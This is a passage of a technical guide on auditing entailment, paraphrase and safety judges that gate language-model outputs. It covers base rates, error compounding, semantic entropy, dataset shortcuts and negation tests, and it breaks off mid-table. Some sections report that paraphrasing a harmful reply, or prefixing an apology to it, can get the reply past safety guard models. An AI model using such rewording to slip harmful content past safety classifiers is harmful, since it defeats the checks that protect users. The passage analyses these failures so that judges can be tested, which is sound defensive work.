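A very high score is usually due more to an easy test than to a good judge. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a benchmark whose errors a language model was asked to write, but scored below 0.7 on errors that models had made without being asked to. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.98 on HaluEval's question-answering task and includes no tests on other benchmarks. A builder should test the judge on the generator's real mistakes, even though collecting them takes longer than having a model write artificial ones.

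### Cost, input length and claim splitting

At Do Rosario and Atef's prices, checking a thousand claims costs about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. They also simulated keeping Jev's verdict when its probability is high and calling Astra otherwise. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims and matched Astra's balanced accuracy, but its false accept rate was 19%, compared with 14% for Astra alone. Sending the same share of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81 and did as well on balanced accuracy. The saving seems to come from calling Astra less often, and there is little evidence that Jev's confidence is a good way to choose which claims to escalate.

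Judges make more errors on longer sources. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, decision model A's balanced accuracy was 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on documents of 800 words or more. Chen and colleagues found larger drops on TRIVIA+. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.73 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on sources over 5,000, and Claude's fell from 0.71 to 0.62. If the gate will check answers against long contracts, the test set needs to include long contracts.

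Some builders split the source into pieces that fit a small classifier. Goswami and Kurra's system uses non-overlapping windows of 320 tokens (words or parts of words), and they acknowledge that it cannot detect an inconsistency that spans two windows. Splitting can also cause errors when a later passage cancels an earlier one. If one window says customers get refunds within 30 days and the next makes an exception for sale items, the first window alone supports the claim that sale items can be refunded, which the full policy contradicts.

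The builder can also split the output so that the judge checks each claim separately, which helps when a mostly correct text contains one wrong detail. One of the LLM-AggreFact datasets pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, 57 of which are unsupported. Hobbs and Hinson's combined checker, which examines the parts of each summary, caught 33 of these unsupported summaries, while decision model A, which checks each summary whole, caught 21. Both figures are rough because there are so few unsupported summaries.

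The same strictness causes false rejects. On claims from Wikipedia, the combined checker accepted 71% of the supported ones and decision model A accepted 88%. In a sample of its errors, the combined checker had often rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial unsupported detail. Schopf and colleagues saw something similar when they told DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts. Its F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.44, and it rejected claims over one unsupported detail that the annotators had accepted because the overall meaning had support. Whether such a rejection is a mistake depends on what the specification requires about completeness.

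### A paraphrase filter that nobody checked on its own output

Pinneri and Louizos's study of safety classifiers shows how much an experiment can depend on its judge. They tested six guard models, a larger and a smaller version of each of Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Each guard estimates the probability that a chatbot's reply is safe and labels the reply safe if that probability is at least 0.5. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and then reworded its own answers. The same model also judged which rewordings had kept the meaning.

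When a guard confidently rated a reply unsafe (a score of 0.25 or less), at least one accepted paraphrase flipped the label in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. For replies confidently rated safe (0.75 or more), the rate was below 1% for every guard. For scores in between, it ranged from 24% to 83%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that rewording a harmful reply will often get it past a guard.

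That reading requires the paraphrases to be good. The main text says that the judge "achieved over 90% precision on high-similarity pairs" from STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The appendix gives a much lower figure. Pinneri and Louizos chose a rating of 4 as the point at which two sentences count as equivalent, and at that point the judge had a precision of 64.1% and a recall of 57.1%. The counts for all 1,379 pairs are:

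| | Rated 4 or higher | Rated below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 193 | 108 |
| Judge rejects | 145 | 933 |

The appendix contains precisions above 90%, but under other conditions. If the gate accepts a pair only when the judge gives its "Yes" a probability of at least 0.98, precision rises to 91.7% (22 of 24 accepted pairs were right) and recall falls to 6.5%. Precision is also 94% if a rating of 3 counts as equivalent, but that is a much looser definition of a paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos describe the probability cut-off as optional and suggest 0.95 as an example, which gives 83% precision and 14.5% recall.

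STS-B is also a poor stand-in for the pairs the judge had to filter. People wrote its sentences, while the study's paraphrases came from Qwen, the same model that judged them. If Qwen misses a difference in meaning when it rewords a sentence, it will probably miss it again when it compares the two versions. In one of the study's examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence lets authorised people in, so the change in score is not clearly a mistake.

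Bad paraphrases probably distort the results most for unsafe replies, because careless rewording can easily soften an insult but usually leaves a harmless reply harmless. Flip rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% for three of the guards also suggest that very few replies were in the confidently unsafe band. The published rates for that band therefore cannot show how often real paraphrases get harmful replies past these guards.

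The hand-written sets are better evidence. Pinneri and Louizos wrote lists of 15 to 18 ways to refuse a request or to agree with the user, and checked them by hand. Not all of these are paraphrases if paraphrases must entail each other. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" does not entail "Let's move on to another topic", and someone who suggests a new topic may be able to help with the old one. This matters little for testing a guard, because both replies are harmless and should be labeled "safe".

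Llama Guard gave each refusal on the list an average score above 0.95, so it usually rated them correctly. But for at least one prompt, it scored "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" 0.96 lower than a longer refusal. Since scores cannot exceed 1, the shorter refusal scored at most 0.04. So even without the filter, we can conclude that a guard can make gross errors over wording alone. The agreement set is harder to interpret, because whether "That's a great point" is safe depends on what the user has just said.

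Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all members of a paraphrase set the same score. The average flip rate across the three bands and six guards fell from 36% to 15%. If some of the sets contained changes of meaning, part of that fall may come from guards learning to ignore differences that matter. However, accuracy rose for five of the six guards on BeaverTails, a separate benchmark with human safety labels, which is reassuring because that result does not depend on the paraphrase filter.

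The flip rates by band can also mislead, whatever the quality of the paraphrases, because replies can move between bands without changing label. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant to make it less confident, cut the larger ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle band from 50% to 3%. It did this only by moving replies between bands, since it cannot change a label when the threshold is 0.5. When Pinneri and Louizos divided the replies at 0.5 instead, training reduced flips among replies labelled unsafe for all six guards. Flips among replies labelled safe rose for five guards but stayed below 4%.

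Labeling a few hundred of the accepted paraphrases by hand would have tested the filter directly and taken little work. *TPA* (2025) ran a similar check before using Claude Opus 4.6 to label new chatbot answers. It compared the model's verdicts with human labels on 450 RAGTruth responses and found 82% agreement. Those responses came from a different generator than the new answers, but the task and the kind of source were the same.

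### What the base rate does to precision

The filter in the guard-model study may have worked better than the judge's 64% precision on STS-B suggests. Only 338 of the 1,379 STS-B pairs (about 25%) were equivalent, and a paraphrasing model should produce equivalent pairs more often than that. The judge accepted 193 of the 338 equivalent pairs (57.1%) and 108 of the 1,041 non-equivalent pairs (10.4%). These two rates are more useful than precision because they don't depend directly on the mix of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs.

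Let b be the base rate, t the share of good pairs that the judge accepts and f its false accept rate. Then the precision of the gate is

b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

If 90% of the candidate paraphrases were good, precision would be 0.514 / (0.514 + 0.010), or about 98%. If only 10% were good, it would be 0.057 / (0.057 + 0.093), or about 38%. Nobody measured what share of Qwen's paraphrases were good, so the true precision could be almost anywhere between these figures. It would be lower still if the judge is more lenient with its own rewordings than with STS-B pairs.

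The same formula applies to Do Rosario and Atef's two judges:

| Base rate | Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrases | Jev, source support | GPT-6 Astra, source support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| 50% | 85% | 78% | 84% |
| 10% | 38% | 28% | 37% |

As with the access rules earlier, any of these gates looks excellent when the generator is good. Differences between judges appear when the generator gets worse, for example when users start asking about a product the documents do not cover. Letting the generator retry after a rejection also changes what reaches the judge (explained in a later section).

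Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara as a rough guide to real base rates. It measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a document. In October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries. If a judge with Jev's error rates checked those summaries, about 2% to 6% of the ones it released would contain unsupported content. These are estimates, because Jev's rates come from other texts. Unsupported content in a strong model's summary is probably subtler than in the benchmark, which would raise the false accept rate.

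A builder therefore needs to measure t and f on separate samples of good and bad items, and bad items are usually scarcer. Estimating a false accept rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 860 bad items. If 95% of outputs are good, finding that many requires a random sample of about 17,000 outputs. Searching for likely failures requires less labelling, but the resulting sample overrepresents the errors that the search finds easily. Once the gate is running, the builder can measure precision directly by labelling a random sample of accepted outputs.

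### How errors add up over sets and long answers

Judges decide one pair at a time, but people often use the verdicts in groups. If a share q of items is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a group of n contains at least one wrong item is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At the 98% precision calculated above for a good paraphraser, 2% of accepted paraphrases are wrong, so 18% of sets of ten (the figure mentioned earlier) and 30% of sets of 18 contain a bad paraphrase. At the 64% precision measured on STS-B, 99% of sets of ten would contain one.

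Enlarging the sets to make the test more thorough therefore also adds flipped replies caused by the filter. The share of individual paraphrases that flip does not rise with set size, so reporting that share avoids the problem. The tester can also reread only the paraphrases that caused a flip, which are usually far fewer than those accepted.

Even a low false-reject rate can block many sound answers when the answers are long. If a gate splits each answer into claims, it might block the answer when the judge rejects any of them. For an answer with 20 sound claims, a judge that wrongly rejects each one independently 2% of the time would cause the gate to block 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, of such answers. To release 95% of them, the judge would have to reject no more than about one sound claim in 400.

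Current judges fall far short of that on benchmark claims. Astra wrongly rejected 26.6% of the supported claims in Do Rosario and Atef's sample. At that rate, an answer with five supported claims would pass only 21% of the time. Ordinary claims are probably easier than benchmark ones, and some of the rejected claims may have been mislabeled, but a builder should calculate this pass rate before choosing an all-or-nothing rule.

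An all-or-nothing rule is more likely to catch a bad answer that contains several errors. If the judge misses 20% of unsupported claims, and its misses are independent, an answer with one such claim has at most a 20% chance of passing, and an answer with three has at most a 0.8% chance. The rule gives no extra protection when the only error is a single wrong dose or date. The builder could instead delete the rejected claims and release the rest, so that a wrong rejection removes one claim rather than the whole answer. But the edited answer needs its own check, because removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one.

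These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are. A judge that performs poorly on one badly scanned document will wrongly reject many claims from it. The errors then fall in fewer answers, so the gate blocks a smaller share of answers than the formula predicts. Measuring the error rate on complete answers avoids this assumption, and the test set should include answers as long as those the gate will check.

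### Grouping answers by meaning with semantic entropy

Some gates use an entailment judge without a source document. They have the generator answer the same question several times and use the judge to measure how much the answers differ in meaning, on the theory that a model that is guessing will answer differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal did this with a measure called semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), cited in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026).

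Suppose a gate collects ten answers to a question about when a bridge opened. The judge compares the answers in pairs, and the software puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "It opened in 1932" and "The opening was in 1932" go together, while "It opened in 1937" starts a new group. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then semantic entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

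If all ten answers give the same year, they form one group with a share of 1, and H is 0. If five say 1932 and five say 1937, H is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5), or 0.69. If all ten differ, H is ln 10, or 2.30. A gate might release an answer when H is below 0.5 and otherwise send it to a person.

One wrong merge can defeat this gate. If the judge labels "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1937" as equivalent, the two groups become one, H falls from 0.69 to 0, and the gate treats an even split between two dates as complete certainty. A single misjudged pair is enough to cause this when the software joins any groups that a positive verdict connects. If the software instead compares each new answer with one representative of each group, the judge has to repeat the mistake, but it may well do so because every pair differs in the same way.

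False rejects raise H instead. If all ten answers give 1932 but the judge fails to recognise two wordings as equivalent, it can split one group of ten into two groups of five, which raises H from 0 to 0.69. The gate then withholds an answer that the generator gave consistently. A builder can test for both mistakes by having people group the answers to about a hundred questions and comparing the H values from their groups with those from the judge's groups.

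Even with perfect grouping, entropy measures only consistency. A generator that has learned the wrong date will repeat it ten times, with an entropy of 0. Answers can also vary when the one under review is supported. Chen and colleagues tested a related method, SelfCheckGPT, which draws extra answers and uses an NLI model to compare them with the original. On RAGTruth it caught 92% to 94% of the answers with unsupported content, but only about 21% of the answers it flagged had any. Their figures imply that it flagged nearly four fifths of all answers. The extra answers came from different models than the originals, which probably made disagreement more common. On TRIVIA+, where the extra answers also came from different models, the better of two versions had an F1 of 0.68, close to the prompted judge's 0.69.

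## Testing for shortcuts learned from the training data

A judge's measured error rates carry over to real use only if it reached its verdicts by comparing the two texts. Some judges score well on a benchmark by using clues in the hypothesis alone or by checking whether the two texts share words. These shortcuts work on test items that resemble the training data, but they can fail on text from a real generator.

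### How crowd workers gave the labels away

To build SNLI, Bowman and colleagues' caption corpus, workers read each caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Doing this quickly encourages habits, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) identifies several in the corpus. For an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a motive or an adjective that the caption did not mention. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody", or said that the people in the photo were sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity.

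The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example about two dogs used "animals outdoors" in the entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

Some words nearly determine the label across the corpus, even though each sentence may be labelled correctly. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 79% of the SNLI training hypotheses containing "outdoors" are entailments and 99.7% of those containing "Nobody" are contradictions.

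Training adjusts a classifier to match the labels, whether it does so by comparing the two texts or by relying on a single word. Relying on a word is usually easier to learn. In MNLI, "some", "sometimes" and "various" are associated with entailment. A gate built on a classifier that has learned this association might favour vague claims, such as "some customers qualify for various discounts", whatever the source says.

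### What a classifier can do without the premise

In 2018, two groups measured how accurately a classifier could label items using only these clues. Gururangan and colleagues hid the premises and trained a simple model on the words and adjacent word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

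Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written sentences to fit a label. There was no gain on three of the five datasets for which people had labelled existing sentences. Poliak and colleagues found no firm rule linking the clues to how a dataset was made, but their results are another reason to test on the generator's own outputs, which nobody wrote with a label in mind.

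Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three leading classifiers of the time, all given both texts, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues later used a stricter split, in which every clue in a hard item points to a wrong label. RoBERTa, a stronger classifier first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, scored 98.9% on their easy items and 75.8% on their hard ones. Some of the gap probably comes from annotators' mistakes, because a wrong label can make an item's clues look misleading.

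### Word overlap as a shortcut

A classifier can also use both texts without working out what either means. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three such shortcuts and introduces HANS, a test set for detecting them.

| Shortcut | What the classifier accepts | Example it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
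| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete clause or phrase from the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

McCoy et al. (2019) expected classifiers trained on MNLI to learn shortcuts such as lexical overlap, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. They expected this because the assumption gives the right answer for 2,158 MNLI training pairs and the wrong one for only 261. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer for half of them.

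McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest available. All four were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. BERT judged that the first sentence entailed the second in every pair that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

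BERT also scored 0% on pairs like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". Company policies often contain such conditions. Given the policy "If the item is faulty, the company pays for return shipping", a judge with this weakness would accept an answer telling every customer that the company pays for return shipping.

The weakness was easy to repair on HANS itself. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy held steady at about 84%. But when they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT did not always handle those types correctly. It had seen many passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis, and it then rejected all the passive sentences that did.

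HANS has been public since 2019, so a current judge may have trained on it. A builder will learn more from a few dozen new pairs made from the gate's own documents, for example by dropping the condition from a policy sentence. Paraphrase judges also make mistakes on pairs that share most of their words, as a later section explains.

### Clues in model-written data, and an attempt to remove them

Developers now often have a language model write the training pairs, as Ramamurthy and colleagues did for their unverifiable claims, but this doesn't remove the clues to the label. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the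 human ones.

The model-written sentences were more repetitive than human-written ones. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Checking the labels would not have exposed the problem, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than for SNLI. Newer models may write more varied sentences, but a developer can test this with little effort by training a hypothesis-only classifier on the new data before using the data.

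If the clues are in the data, the developer can try to stop the judge from learning them. One method, called a product of experts, trains the judge alongside a hypothesis-only model and multiplies their probabilities before comparing the result with the label. The judge learns little from pairs that the hypothesis-only model already labels correctly and confidently, so it learns mostly from the other pairs. The developer discards the hypothesis-only model after training.

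*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) tests a simpler variant on SNLI with a small classifier. Each training pair is weighted in proportion to 1/c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence, so pairs with strong clues count for less. Accuracy went from 89.30% to 89.10%, a difference of about 20 test items that could easily be due to chance. The share of verdicts that matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

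Accuracy on SNLI was very unlikely to show a benefit, because the test items contain the same clues as the training data. The fall in agreement is more relevant but hard to trust. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The higher figure is inconsistent with the other reported figures, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 46.8% of items. If the lower figure is correct, the hypothesis-only model was much weaker than the simple model from 2018 and probably missed many of the clues it was supposed to find.

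### Whether a particular judge uses the clues

A high hypothesis-only score on a dataset shows that a judge trained on it could have learned to ignore the premise, but a judge that saw both texts in training may have learned to compare them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose SNLI items whose labels a simple model could guess, often from the hypothesis alone, and edited each premise so that the correct label changed.

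For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows once the premise is edited so that the ox is carrying her through the Sahara. A RoBERTa classifier trained on both the original and edited texts was right on 76% of the 100 pairs that changed from entailment to another label. It must have been using the premises, but it was less accurate than on ordinary SNLI items, where it scored 91%. A gate using this classifier would have wrongly passed up to 24 of those 100 pairs.

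A dataset with a low hypothesis-only score can still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. It then solved 15% of the SNLI items it had previously got wrong. In one item, the extra word was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. Children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it, so "camera" together with "crying" suggests a contradiction, even though the presence of a camera doesn't rule out crying.

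To find out whether a particular judge uses the premise, the auditor has to change the premise and run the judge again. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random, and counted how often the verdict changed. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the verdict should nearly always change to neutral.

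After the swap, the verdicts of fine-tuned classifiers changed at least 97% of the time on pairs from the PASCAL contests, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI, depending on the model. Some of the unchanged verdicts were contradictions, which a gate would block anyway, so an auditor should count only the acceptances that did not change.

The prompt also affected the results. A GPT-3 model from 2022 changed its verdicts on MNLI 93% of the time when the prompt contained no worked examples and 62% of the time when it contained three sets of them, although the examples raised the model's accuracy on the normal test. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the benchmark. Because of the prompt's effect, a builder should run the swap with the exact prompt that the gate will use.

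As a remedy, Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs, labelled neutral, to one classifier's training data. The share of verdicts that changed after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The classifier had trained on the same kind of mismatch that the test uses, so it may still miss subtler ones. A judge that only counts shared words would also do well on this test, because an unrelated premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

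### Claims that an LLM judge already knows

A prompted judge may never have been trained on SNLI or MNLI, but its pretraining data contained many facts about the world. It may therefore accept a claim because the claim is true, even if the source does not support it. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares this to the hypothesis-only problem but traces it to pretraining, so cleaning up the NLI data would not fix it.

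Shortcuts learned from the training data matter because a source can differ from what is usually true. For example, a judge trained on hundreds of refund policies may accept "customers have 30 days to return an item" for a shop whose policy doesn't mention a deadline.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B accept a hypothesis more often when they already label it true. They first asked each model, without a premise, whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then paired the hypotheses with premises that named the same people or things but described a random other relation. For the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas, for example, they replaced the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" with "George Bush resided in Texas", which does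 not entail it. The models wrongly accepted hypotheses about twice as often when they had labelled them true beforehand (1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times, respectively).

About a tenth of the random premises did entail their hypotheses, so some of the apparent false accepts were correct, but this probably explains little of such a large ratio.

Familiar names also helped the models recognise valid inferences. GPT-3.5 accepted 92% of the true entailments with their original names, 76% when the names were replaced with placeholders such as "location X", and 55% when they were replaced with other well-known names. Some replacements produced odd sentences, such as ones about Helsinki exporting apples, which may account for part of the drop. Still, a judge that behaves like this will block valid answers more often when they are about a new company or product than when they are about a famous one.

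Telling the models to ignore what they had memorised made little difference. NVIDIA's prompt, described earlier, relies on a similar instruction, telling the judge to use only the evidence. Current models follow instructions far better than those of 2023, so McKenna and colleagues' figures justify testing a current judge but don't reliably predict how it will perform.

The false accepts matter more than their average rate suggests. When a generator adds a claim that its source does not support, the claim often comes from the generator's pretraining data. A judge trained on similar text was probably trained on the claim too, so this bias often makes the judge more likely to accept the claims that are most important to block.

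### Apologies and other matters of style

Safety judges can also respond to the wording of a reply. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 which of two chatbot replies was safer, or whether they tied. In one test, the two replies were identical except that one began with an apology. The apologetic reply might say "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then supply the conspiracy-theory tweets the user had asked for. The right answer is a tie because both replies contain the same harmful content.

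Most judges preferred the apologetic version. The share of comparisons it won, minus the share it lost, was 97 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o. Command R preferred the other version (−49), and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected (−2). This test measures how often a judge preferred the apology but not how strongly, because even a slight preference can decide between two nearly identical texts.

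When the replies came from different chatbots, which is closer to normal use, adding apologies to one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points. That is still enough to reverse a close comparison. The order of the replies had a larger effect, up to 29 points.

Length had little effect. Rewording a reply to make it longer changed win rates by no more than about two points, and in the near-identical test most of the judges that responded to length preferred the shorter version. In earlier studies that found judges favour long answers, the longer answers often also contained more information.

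Agreement with human labels poorly predicted which judges would resist these effects. A majority vote of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, did better than most single judges but was still affected by apologies and order. These judges compared replies for safety, so the results may not carry over to a judge that checks one claim against a source. They apply more directly to a gate in which a model rates whether replies are safe. A builder can test a current model by adding an apology to a few hundred harmful replies and counting the verdicts that change.

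### The audit

An audit for these shortcuts changes the judge's input in ways that have a known effect on the correct verdict, then compares acceptance rates. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same principle to judges that look for the mistake in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves one cue and leaves the mistake in place, so only the cue can explain a different answer.

The auditor starts with claims that people have confirmed are supported by their sources and, without showing the judge those sources, asks it whether each claim is true. The answers separate familiar claims from unfamiliar ones. A trained classifier can't answer that question, so the auditor can instead train a hypothesis-only model on the classifier's training data and group the claims by whether that model predicts entailment.

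The judge then sees each claim under five conditions. The counts below are invented, for a test with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar claims.

| What the judge sees with the claim | Correct verdict | Familiar claims accepted | Unfamiliar claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Accept | 94 | 90 |
| No source | Reject | 35 | 5 |
| Unrelated source | Reject | 12 | 1 |
| Original source without the supporting passage | Reject | 30 | 8 |
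| Original source, with names replaced in both texts | Accept | 82 | 88 |

With the original sources, this judge looks good on both groups. With unrelated sources, it should reject all 200 claims, but it accepts 12 familiar ones and only 1 unfamiliar one. That difference is unlikely to be chance, which indicates that what the judge learned about a claim in training is affecting its verdict.

Removing the supporting passage is a harder and more realistic test, because the rest of the source still covers the right topic and uses many of the same words. In this test, the judge accepts 30 of 100 familiar claims and 8 of 100 unfamiliar ones, or 19% overall. If nine in ten of the generator's unsupported claims are familiar, the gate will wrongly accept about 28% of them (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 8%).

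The 35 familiar claims accepted without a source are harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues warn that an input with a missing part is unlike anything in a classifier's training data, so the verdict may reflect the strange format. An LLM judge might treat an empty source as a request to check the claim from memory. These acceptances still matter if document retrieval sometimes fails. The simplest protection is to have the software block any answer that arrives without a source.

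Replacing names should leave every verdict unchanged. Acceptances of familiar claims fall from 94 to 82, so at least 12 depend on the original names. Acceptances of unfamiliar claims barely change, which suggests the replacements do not make the texts harder to follow. The auditor should replace each name with one of the same type and leave out claims that depend on what a name refers to. For instance, replacing Paris with Tokyo would break the inference that Algerians in Paris are in France.

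People need to check a sample of the altered pairs before relying on the counts. Elazar and colleagues read 50 swapped pairs from each dataset and found that random premises almost always gave a neutral pair for MNLI, but only 70% of the time for SNLI. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman, so two of them can seem to be about the same person. Company documents can cause a similar problem because many pages repeat the same terms, and a supposedly unrelated page may support the claim. Deleting one passage also fails to remove the support if another passage makes the same point.

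If the judge accepts none of 100 familiar claims paired with unrelated sources, its true acceptance rate for such pairs could still be as high as about 3%.

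## Testing negation, quantifiers and scope

The audit in the last section replaces or removes whole passages, but changing a single word can also reverse the correct verdict. A gate that fails to distinguish "Patients may drink alcohol while taking the drug" from "Patients may not drink alcohol while taking the drug" could release dangerous advice.

Similarity scores are particularly bad at telling apart sentences that differ only by a word such as "not". Many embedding models average the vectors of a text's words. Suppose, to simplify, that a sentence has 20 words whose vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. If adding "not" adds one more such vector, the cosine similarity of the two averages is √(20/21), or 0.976. A real network also adjusts each word's vector to its context, so "not" can shift the others. But training mostly teaches the model to place texts on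 the same topic close together, and a rule and its opposite share a topic.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, measured a similar weakness in longer texts. Groups of AI agents gave verdicts on claims about the climate, and a language model then wrote 350 accounts of their reasoning. Of these, 150 were faithful. The other 200 kept the right verdict and citations, but 100 gave unsupported reasoning and 100 made a "scope shift", which changed a time span, a quantifier or the strength of a causal claim. The researchers compared each account with a single embedding that summarised the agents' original reasoning.

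The embedding's AUROC was 77.0% for replaced reasoning and 61.7% for scope shifts, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC measures how well a score ranks items, so it does not show how many errors a gate would stop. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the faithful accounts, the embedding caught 29% of the replaced reasoning and 10% of the scope shifts. Both rates would be too low for a gate, and the rate for scope shifts was only twice the false alarm rate.

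In a related experiment, counting the words that each text shared with most of the agents' answers detected scope shifts much better than an embedding did, with an AUROC of 87% to 90% compared with 62% to 63%. The count keeps every word, including the one that changed, but it requires trusted answers for comparison, and an attacker could defeat it by rearranging the words in those answers. An NLI classifier reached only 65% in a smaller test, although Xu and colleagues scored it on contradiction alone. A claim widened from "some" to "all" is usually neutral with respect to the original, so a gate that requires entailment might catch more.

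### Scope and the direction of inference

The scope of a word such as "not" is the part of the sentence it applies to. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) give the example "I do not call customer service often." Here "not" applies to "call customer service often", so the speaker may call now and then. A judge that applied "not" to "call" alone would accept the claim that the speaker never calls.

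Yanaka and Yamamoto gave two small models ten worked examples and had them mark the scope in new sentences. Qwen3-4B was right 76% of the time when it copied out the words in scope, but only 33% when it had to give just the last of those words. Copying out the whole phrase includes giving its last word, so much of the gap must come from the answer format. An auditor should therefore test scope with ordinary accept-or-reject verdicts rather than by asking the judge to mark up sentences.

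Some sentences leave the scope of negation open. "All patients did not improve" can mean that nobody improved or that some people did not. Under the strict rule on ambiguity, a gate should release a claim based on this sentence only if the claim follows from both readings.

Scope matters for entailment because it determines whether a broader or a narrower word keeps a sentence true. "Some dogs are barking" entails "Some animals are barking." In that position "some" is upward monotone, meaning that we can replace "dogs" with a broader term. "No dogs are barking" does not entail "No animals are barking", because a seal might be. It does entail "No puppies are barking", so "no" is downward monotone. The direction can differ between the two halves of a sentence:

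| Sentence | "dogs" can become | "are barking" can become |
|---|---|---|
| Some dogs are barking | Something broader | Something broader |
| No dogs are barking | Something narrower | Something narrower |
| All dogs are barking | Something narrower | Something broader |
| Most dogs are barking | Neither | Something broader |
| At most three dogs are barking | Something narrower | Something narrower |

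The habits of SNLI's crowd workers encourage judges to accept claims that replace a term with a broader one. A judge that has learned to do this will do well on sentences with "some" and badly on sentences with "no". For example, given a report that no patients under 65 had side effects, it might accept the claim that no patients had side effects.

### Minimal pairs for a safety rule

The most direct test is to take sentences from the documents the gate will use and change one small thing. The table shows this for instructions about an imaginary drug. The gate should reject all nine altered claims when the source is the premise.

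| Word | Source | Altered claim | Effect of the edit |
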